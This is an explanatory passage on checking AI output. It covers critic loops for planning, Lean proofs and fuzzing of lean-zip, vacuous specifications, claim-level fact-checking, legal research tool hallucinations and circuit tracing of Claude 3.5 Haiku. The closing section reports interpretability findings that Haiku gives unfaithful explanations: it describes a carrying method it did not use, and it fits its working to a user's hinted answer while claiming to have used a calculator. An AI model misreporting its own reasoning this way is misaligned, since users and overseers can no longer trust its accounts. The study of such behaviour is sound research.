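In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University proposed a different arrangement called LLM-Modulo. The model writes a complete plan, and outside programs called critics check it for faults. A controller collects the faults they find and sends them back to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when the plan passes every critic or the system runs out of attempts.

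The team's standard test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose B is on A and the goal is to put A on B. If the model proposes picking up A, the critic simulates the move and reports that B is in the way. The model can then propose putting B on the table, picking up A, and placing it on B. The critic simulates this plan too and reports that it reaches the goal.

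On its own, GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan checker VAL, it solved 82%. When the objects and actions had meaningless names but the rules stayed the same, it solved only about 10%, even with feedback.

That 10% reflects failures to find a plan. As long as the critic and its rules are right, the system returns nothing rather than an invalid plan, which is much safer for the user.

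Kambhampati's team argued that language models can't plan by themselves, but newer models have considerably weakened that claim. In September 2024, the team tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Without a critic, it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the versions with meaningless names. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 was competitive with LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard planning tasks, although it too did worse when they disguised the names.

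Outside critics are still useful despite these results. In the 2024 tests, o1-preview often produced a plan for problems that had no solution. Today's models probably do this less, but a critic would reject every such plan, however persuasive the model's explanation. However, someone has to write the critic. This is easy for block-stacking problems but harder for a family holiday, where a program can check the budget and the train times but not whether the children will enjoy the trip.

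### A proof that covers every input

Contracts and critics check one answer at a time, whereas a proof about a program can cover every input, including those nobody has thought to try. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) notes that the engineers behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it.

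Language models may change this. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. With little human guidance, Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to a Lean version called lean-zip. It wrote a readable implementation, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. A faster version was still in development in February 2026.

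In ordinary notation, the main theorem is:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This holds at every compression level for any data smaller than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes). The limit ensured that the fixed number of computing steps allowed in Claude's proof was large enough, and is unrelated to how compression works. By June, Lean project slides showed a version in which the user chooses the maximum size.

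The theorem guarantees that a user who compresses a file and then decompresses it will get the same file back, which rules out a whole class of serious bugs. But a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, without saving any space. The existing tests help because a compressor that did nothing would presumably fail them.

The round-trip theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed. A decompressor receives damaged files and files that attackers have built to crash it, and the theorem doesn't cover those. In slides from March, de Moura describes the code as proved correct "for every possible input", which is fair for the compressor, up to the size limit, but not for the decompressor.

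In April 2026, kirancodes reported testing lean-zip with this kind of file in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see if any make it misbehave. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the work, again Claude, wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried nearly 106 million inputs.

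Fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did reveal two faults elsewhere. The absence of memory errors is probably due more to Lean's own safeguards than to the round-trip theorem, which isn't about memory.

One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems about it. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of billions of gigabytes crashed the program.

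The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. The computer holds this total as a 64-bit number, which goes back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes but allowed far more data to be written there. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of error to take control of a program.

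The runtime belongs to the trusted base. The theorem about lean-zip was true, but the runtime didn't behave as the theorem assumed. The bug behind the false Collatz disproof, by contrast, made Lean accept a false theorem. The runtime flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

### Incomplete specifications

A specification is the formal statement of what a program has to do. If it leaves out something the user wanted, a wrong program can satisfy it, and the proof that it does will still be valid. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) illustrates this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The paper's deliberately weak specification requires only that the result isn't negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list [5, 3, 7], where the correct answer is 7.

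A stricter specification would require the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. That rules out 0 but not 1,000. Also requiring the result to appear in the list leaves 7 as the only possible answer. People miss the gaps in the weaker versions because they sound reasonable when read quickly.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often AI-written specifications are this thin. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny program can include "ensures" clauses, which state what must be true of its result. The team rebuilt a published system that writes Python programs by way of Dafny and used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to generate 1,640 solutions to the simple programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark.

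Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but only 5.3% of those contained any "ensures" clause, which specifies what a correct result must satisfy. For the rest, the verifier checked properties such as whether the program would eventually stop, but had no specification of the right answer to check against. On harder tasks from LiveCodeBench, it accepted 92.2% of the solutions, and about 11% of those contained an "ensures" clause.

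The paper's headline figure is even lower, at 1.9%. This is the share of accepted HumanEval solutions with an "ensures" clause that referred to a definition in the separate specification file. The figure makes the system look worse than it was, because a clause can describe the result fully without referring to another file. The original system's prompt also had no instruction to write these clauses. The system's designers did nothing wrong, but anyone who read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% proved correct" would have been badly misled.

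Requiring a specification helps but doesn't solve the problem. In the team's own system, every accepted program must satisfy a clause tied to the specification, yet 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% on another. Some failures may come from faulty tests or the conversion into Rust, but incomplete or wrong specifications probably explain many of them.

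One remedy is to test the specification itself. The benchmark VeriContest turns a specification into a small program and runs it on answers already known to be right or wrong. A specification that accepts 0 as the largest number in [5, 3, 7] fails. In the shirt example, a specification that requires only an original price above $40 would accept the wrong answer of $48, and the developer would know to tighten it. These tests can reveal only the gaps that the examples cover.

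De Moura suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one. He wrote a few lines of Lean that apply a function to every item in a tree of data, then asked an AI system for a version that handles the tree differently and a proof that both give the same result. The system produced about 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. The simple program gives an answer for every input, so it fully specifies what the output should be. But any mistake in it carries over to the fast version. If the specification for the shirt is mistakenly written as 40 × 1.2, the fast version will provably return $48.

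### How much software models can verify

Proofs about small, well-defined programs now take little effort. The blog ImperialViolet describes writing a decompressor for Zstandard, a compression format, and trying to prove that its decoding table is always well formed. The format's specification supplies three sample tables for testing. Several language models proved the property for every table the program can build, in about 20 minutes each, though they had to rewrite some of the code to make the proof easier. The decompressor, which the post calls a toy, runs ten times slower than the standard one.

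Larger projects still need people. According to the Lean project's slides, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days with Claude's help. He estimated the work would have taken five or six months without AI. Claude did the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to come up with the new proof strategies.

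Benchmark scores depend heavily on how much of the work the benchmark supplies. DafnyBench provides 782 programs with their specifications and asks only for the hints that the verifier needs to complete each proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the best score when DafnyBench was released was 68%, from Claude 3 Opus. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7%, which leaves the benchmark close to saturated, using a system that repeatedly revises its attempt in response to the verifier's error messages.

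Real software is harder because each proof depends on definitions spread across many files. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 proof tasks from existing Lean projects, and AI provers tuned for mathematics did poorly on them. Success rates were lower for proofs that depended on more of the surrounding code. Giving the models only the relevant definitions, rather than the whole project, helped somewhat.

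The most demanding of these tests is *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 43 real software projects converted into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. In the main test, an AI agent receives the specifications and must write both the code and the proofs. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification. The best agent solved 27 of the 43. Ten projects were not solved by any agent, even when the code was already written.

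The results from August don't yet support De Moura's argument in February that AI capability was no longer the barrier to verified software, and that the remaining work was to improve tools such as Lean. Ye and colleagues found that agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building lemmas that many proofs could share. On the harder projects, agents also rewrote code in ways that broke finished proofs. Both problems look like failures of planning, though better tools might help.

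One bank ledger specification in *Vero* requires that if an account doesn't exist yet, creating it gives it a balance of zero. A program could meet this specification and still empty every other account. *Vero* therefore requires several specifications to constrain each function, and people review all of them.

Even these reviewed specifications contained errors. Some errors make a task impossible, because no program could satisfy the specification or because the supplied code doesn't. *Vero* lets agents submit a formal proof that a task is impossible, and while the team was building the benchmark, these proofs exposed several mistakes that the reviewers had missed. But they can't expose a specification that is too weak, because it accepts correct programs as well as some wrong ones, so the task is still possible.

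Models do far worse when they have to write the specification too. Vempaty and colleagues cite VeriContest's published results for its LeetCode problems, where the best model, GPT-5.5, completed the whole task 5.5% of the time. Their own system reached 7.8%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because it had more attempts and could repair its mistakes.

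## Checking factual claims by search

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but checking a claim about when a bridge opened or what a court decided requires finding a source and comparing the claim with it. Language models can now do both. Some search for evidence about an existing answer, and others search before they write one.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer may contain dozens of factual claims, most of them right, so rating the whole answer true or false is not very informative. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses a language model to check each claim separately.

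Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Forth Bridge, near Edinburgh, and part of the answer is "It opened in 1890, carries trains and is the longest bridge in Scotland." SAFE works as follows:

1. The model splits the sentence into three claims, one about the opening date, one about trains and one about length.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, here by replacing "it" with "the Forth Bridge". A search for "it opened in 1890" would be useless.
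3. It discards any claim that is irrelevant to the question. All three stay.
4. It writes a Google query for each claim, reads the results, and can search again if it needs more.
5. It decides whether the results support each claim. They support the date and the trains, but they show that the Tay Bridge is longer, so the model marks the claim about length "not supported".

The label "not supported" covers claims that the results contradict and claims that they never mention. An obscure but true fact can therefore fail.

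If S claims are supported and N are not, the answer's precision is

precision = S / (S + N)

which is 2/3 for the bridge sentence. A chatbot could get perfect precision by stating one safe fact and stopping, so SAFE's designers also measure recall up to K, where K is the number of supported facts that a reader would like:

recall up to K = min(S / K, 1)

Facts beyond K earn nothing extra. The combined score, F1@K, is

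F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

or zero if no claim is supported. For a reader who wants four facts, the bridge sentence has a recall of 2/4 and a combined score of 0.57. Two more correct facts would raise precision to 4/5, recall to 1 and the combined score to 0.89.

A low K favours short, careful answers, while a high K favours long ones. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to be more factual, sets K at 100. It also replaces Google with a search of Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but the correlation for unsupported claims was only 0.82. Presumably, failing to find evidence depends more on the source searched than finding it does.

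### Agreement with people is not accuracy

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers who had already labelled about 16,000 claims from biographies. SAFE gave the same label 72% of the time. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements and decided that SAFE was right in 76, the crowd workers in 19, and neither in 5. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

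If every label that SAFE and the crowd workers agreed on was correct, SAFE's accuracy would be about 93%, which is the 72% of claims where they agreed plus roughly three-quarters of the remaining 28%. But the team examined only disagreements, and a model and a crowd worker can make the same mistake, so 93% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The comparison also favoured SAFE, because the crowd workers had checked claims against Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web. Gary Marcus objected to the paper's description of SAFE as "superhuman" because crowd workers are not professional fact-checkers. He was right, but a cheap checker that is more accurate than crowd workers is still useful.

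### Legal tools that search before they answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then uses these passages to write its answer. Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted this as a way to eliminate hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

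Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

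The Stanford-led team counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. It counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Its definition of hallucination is much broader than LexisNexis's. When the team asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool cited a real case by a different judge. The link worked, so the citation was hallucination-free by the company's definition.

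| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI looks safer than Westlaw mainly because it answers so little. It searches only guides written by its owner's lawyers, not cases and statutes. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a search tool.

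Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI averaged 219, so Westlaw had more chances to make a mistake, and an answer failed if it contained even one false statement. Scoring each claim separately, as SAFE does, would have given Westlaw a better score. But the other statements in an answer are of little help to a lawyer who relies on the false one.

Both companies disputed the results. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, complained that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product. The company had refused the researchers' three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. It then gave them access, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as the product tested first. LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate and that an update had addressed many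 of the problems.

After the Westlaw results were published, Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy and that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. This reply has some merit, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and say they weren't estimating the error rate in everyday use. However, the tools also did badly on the general research questions, which are much closer to ordinary legal work. Neither company supported its reply with data that outsiders could check.

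### Newer tests of legal tools

The 2024 figures describe old products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's version of CoCounsel followed in August.

The most encouraging newer result is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which gave 200 research questions from law firms to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers who couldn't use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy, as did ChatGPT. On the overall score, which also covered citations and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The specialist tools did better than ChatGPT mainly on the quality of their sources, where they scored six points higher.

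Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing from the report. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so its results probably overstate the industry's performance.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two market leaders on a narrower task, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Lexis+ AI got 64% right and Westlaw's survey tool 58%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%, and Westlaw's tool came close to doing that, with 596 false yeses. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%.

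That comparison wasn't entirely fair to the companies. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. They also found mistakes in the answer key and corrected them only for STARA, whose score rose to 92%. The commercial tools would probably have gained too, though not nearly enough to catch up.

CoCounsel's error rate is still unclear. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 case in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The case shows that errors still occur, but one brief isn't enough to estimate how often.

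### Citations in research agents' reports

A deep research agent runs many searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations that is often several pages long. A reader who sees a citation after nearly every sentence may assume that someone has checked every citation.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives results from the FACT framework, which tests whether each cited page supports the claim it is cited for. Accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. At those rates, about 11 of the citations in a 50-citation report would fail the test if OpenAI's agent wrote it, and about 3 if Claude did. The range is a better guide than the ranking because both products have changed since.

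Citation accuracy leaves out claims that have no citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, therefore scores every claim. A cited claim gets 1 for recall if its sources fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. For an uncited claim, a judge model determines whether it needed a citation. Precision measures whether the cited passages are relevant, so an agent can't score well by attaching many links when only one is relevant.

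Agents can lose good citations when they revise a report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested how well agents improve their own reports. When Perplexity's Sonar agent reflected on its drafts, 68% of the new versions had no citations. Reports from OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations. A check on the first draft is therefore weak evidence about the version that the user reads.

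Many agents also divide the work, with one model planning, several taking notes and another writing. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence of the final report with the plan and the notes to find which step introduced a mistake. A sentence can match the notes and still be false if the note-taker misread the page.

### What the factuality benchmarks measure

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's set of four factuality tests. Models answer questions from memory, answer questions with a search engine, describe images, and write long answers based only on a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average in December 2025, at 68.8%, but its individual scores ranged from 46.1% on images to 83.8% with search.

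The search test has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps. To name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, for example, a model must first identify the creator and then compare his films. Every model uses the same search engine.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 87.6% | 3.4 |
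| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 85.5% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 79.6% | 4.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 88.2% | 4.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 22.2% | 89.7% | 4.0 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the table still shows how much the ranking depends on the measure. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the fewest correct answers, but when it did answer, it was right most often, which matters more to someone who plans to act on the answers. Searching more didn't guarantee a better score either, since Gemini 3 Pro searched least.

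The document test is less reliable because language models grade the answers. Google compared its two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with human ratings of 320 answers. The published rates imply that people found unsupported claims in 68 of them. Gemini caught 33 of the 68 and wrongly rejected 42 other answers, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. A judge that approved everything would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either model did. The scores may still rank models roughly correctly, but a score of 69% on this test doesn't mean that people would find 69% of the answers fully supported.

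### When the model doesn't search

A model that answers from memory can invent both a fact and its source. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated, meaning that the case didn't exist or the reference belonged to a different case. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.57% for the newer GPT-5.1.

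Models answer factual questions much more accurately when they search. Google's search test excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. With search, the same model got 60% of the remaining questions right. Some of that gain is luck, because a model that fails a question once may get it right on a second try even without search, but luck can't explain most of the gain.

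Software can also look up every citation and reject any that doesn't exist. This takes little effort and would have stopped many of the fake cases that reach judges. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. But the trend may have turned. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of the year. More careful lawyers and better tools are both plausible explanations.

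### When the source is wrong

The answer key for the unemployment insurance questions came from the US Department of Labor, whose lawyers spend more than six months a year compiling it. It listed ten states with self-employment assistance programmes or laws that authorise them. STARA found five more, and Afane and colleagues confirmed them in the statutes. A fact-checker that relied on the department's list would have marked true claims about those five states as false.

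The remedy is to check the primary source rather than rely on the summary. Doing so raised STARA's score from 83% to 92%, but it takes more work and is only possible when the source is public.

Sources also go out of date. Lexis+ AI described the California decision *Arturo D.* as good law while citing the case that overturned it. Legal databases already flag overturned cases, so a tool could check for a flag before relying on a case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool removed citations to flagged cases but left the claims based on them in the answer, which would make the least reliable statements the hardest to check. A better design would remove the claim too, or keep the citation and show the warning.

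### When the model misreads a good source

The researchers received an answer from Westlaw's tool stating that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game *Second Life*. The cited opinion contains similar words, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Reasoning errors of this kind contributed to 61% of hallucinations from Westlaw's tool and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI, where poor retrieval was the most common cause. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool.

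A second model can compare each claim with the passage it cites. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 legal excerpts, many with planted errors. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors overall. It caught 83.2% of the cases where a brief misstated what a court had decided, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers are hard to find in free databases.

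The checker's main weakness is false alarms. The team's combined score of 55% implies that only about four in ten of GPT-5's warnings were right. A real brief would probably have a smaller share of bad citations than the test did, so the warnings would be even less reliable. A few of the apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes that human lawyers had made years before language models existed. The checker is accurate enough to flag citations for a lawyer to review, but not to delete them automatically.

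### When the sources copy one another

Several pages may agree only because they all repeat the same mistake. In a 2014 *New Yorker* article, Eric Randall described how an American student edited Wikipedia's page on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add a name he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia then cited one of them as its source. SAFE would probably have marked the name as supported, because it doesn't check whether the pages it finds are independent.

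In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed a way to detect when one source has copied another. Independent sources often agree on the truth but are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake, so shared mistakes suggest copying. The researchers applied this to online bookshops that disagreed about who had written certain books. Giving less weight to suspected copies identified the right authors more often than a majority vote did.

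Bookshop listings suit this method because each shop lists many books, so a shop that copies another has many chances to repeat its errors. An ordinary web search may find five pages that have only one claim in common. The checker then has to trace that claim through links and dates to the earliest page, and ask how its author could have known.

### When true facts are joined by a bad inference

A checker that splits a sentence into separate claims can miss an error in how they are connected. For example, "The first Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, and the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 to replace it" gives both dates correctly, but the bridges cross different estuaries, and the Tay Bridge was replaced in 1887. If the checker splits the sentence into the collapse and the opening, and drops "to replace it", every claim passes.

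In 2025, Zheng, Lapata and Pan built a test of this weakness called MontageLie. They rearranged true statements into misleading stories and tested whether automatic checkers could tell them from honest ones. The checkers, including those that split a text into claims, scored below 65% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Their own method, which also checks whether events are in the right order, did more than 8% better than earlier claim-by-claim methods. It wouldn't catch the Tay Bridge sentence, though, because the order there is correct.

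A checker could instead treat the link as a separate claim ("the Forth Bridge replaced the Tay Bridge") and search for that. This works when somebody has written about the link, but it is much harder when the conclusion is new, as it often is in legal argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check not only that a citation is real but also that the authority justifies the claim for that court, on that date and at that stage of the case. Where the governing rules are explicit, a formal check of the kind AWS sells can test the step from the facts to the conclusion. But most legal disputes are about how to read the rules, which a lawyer would still have to judge.

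## How a model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

A calculator can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95, but it can't show how a language model got 95. Knowing how would help predict which sums the model will get wrong, and test whether the model's own account of its working is true. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, and found that the model's explanation didn't match what they had traced.

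### Two paths to 95

To add 36 and 59, Haiku works out the sum's approximate size and its last digit separately. One internal path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a rough total near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method and every step is correct, but nothing in the paths the team traced corresponds to carrying a 1. The team found the same paths when they traced the answer within this conversation, so Haiku hadn't switched methods.

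Part of the account is true, since the model does combine the 6 with the 9. The rest probably comes from textbooks. A model's explanation need not describe its method because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do sums through a separate process that adjusts its weights until its answers improve.

### Finding the features

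A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using a much larger set of units, called features. Haiku's version has 30 million. Training makes this total as small as possible:

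reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error measures how far the second network's output is from the original. The sparsity penalty rises as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, each feature could respond to a mix of unrelated things, as the neurons do. The penalty leaves only about 235 of the 30 million features active at a typical word or word fragment, and many of them correspond to something a person can name.

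Researchers usually name a feature by reading passages of text that activate it. For addition, the team was able to give Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which ones activated each feature. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one for particular last digits appears as a grid. The plots revealed several labelling mistakes. For example, the team had concluded from ordinary text that a feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5", which would also cover 7 plus 8. Similar mistakes are harder to catch in features for vaguer concepts, such as whether a request is harmful, because there is no complete set of cases to plot.

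### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others, and the output, on one input. Its starting points are the words of the prompt, and its end points are the model's likely next words. Active features lie in between, joined by arrows. The strength of each arrow is

influence of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

If a feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 2 and its weight to the "6 plus 9" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. A feature becomes active if the sum of the contributions it receives passes a threshold.

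The model needs a "6 plus 9" feature because each feature adds up its inputs. Suppose a single feature had to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Each number would contribute a fixed amount, so the combined input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would equal that for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both passed the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would have to pass too, and the feature would wrongly activate for a sum of 4 or 6. The model avoids this by first detecting particular combinations of digits, much as people memorise that 6 plus 9 is 15.

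Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Software removes the parts that have little effect on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand. The two paths to 95 are therefore a simplification, and the version in *Circuit Tracing* has a third path that estimates the total with medium precision.

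### Testing the graph by intervention

Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out when discussing probes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they reversed the activity of the "ends in 6" features, Haiku confidently answered 98. The last digit now matched that of 9 plus 9, while the estimate of the total was mostly intact. Reversing the features for the rough size of each number disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

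The 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because a model that treated 36 as 39 and then carried the 1 would also get 98. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" features was a better test. Haiku's answers then spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model still had the approximate total but had lost the last digit. The result of suppressing "ends in 9" fitted poorly, because the answer was 91 although 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The team warns against reading too much into the exact digits.

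The same features were also active in text that contained no sum. In one example, Haiku had to give the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out the year after 1959, so the year can be found by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. The "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model predicted that year, and replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. Someone who saw only the model's answers would struggle to guess that it uses the same features to date journals and to add numbers.

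### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it, so this method is too slow to check a chatbot's answers as it produces them. Other researchers are training classifiers to analyze the graphs instead.

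The graphs also describe a replacement model, in which the features replace Haiku's neurons. For each prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, so the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, though it may compute that output differently. When the researchers made the same change to both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Without these corrections, the best replacement for a smaller test model predicted the same next word as the original for only half of a set of prompts.

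The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. In one test, a user asked in scrambled capitals for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace how the model recognised the request.

The method also doesn't explain attention, the part of a model that selects which earlier words to draw on. It takes those selections as given. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku chose B because a feature had marked B as correct. It omits the interesting step, which is how the model identified B (1945) as correct.

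Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that this whole approach is flawed because tools applied after training add their own approximation errors and can't reliably correct a model's behaviour. He would rather build models with readable checkpoints, such as a refund amount that someone can inspect and change before the model continues. His complaint is mostly fair, since the addition experiments did change Haiku's behaviour, but only one prompt at a time and after hours of work. His alternative doesn't yet exist for general-purpose models, and he lists the obstacles to building one.

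### Right answers and faithful explanations

An explanation can be faithful to the model's computation or not, whether the answer is right or wrong, so there are four combinations.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | Haiku's working for √0.64 | The program that priced the shirt at $48 |
| Unfaithful explanation | Haiku's account of 36 + 59 | Haiku's working for cos(23423), with a hint |

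For √0.64, Haiku wrote that it would find the square root of 64, and the attribution graph shows that it did. But Haiku can't calculate cos(23423). When a user asked for five times this cosine and claimed to have got 4 by hand, Haiku's working gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph shows that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. The correct value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. When the team changed the suggested answer, the working changed to fit. Similar suggestions didn't stop Haiku from getting √64 right. Without any suggestion, Haiku apparently guessed the cosine and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

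A model can give a right answer with an unfaithful explanation because different valid methods often lead to the same answer. The school method Haiku describes gives 95, and so does the method it actually uses, just as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code reach the same theorem by different arguments. A check on the explanation will pass, but it will verify a method the model didn't use. On the next sum, a teacher who believed Haiku's explanation would expect any mistake to come from a forgotten carry, when a bad estimate of the total is more likely.

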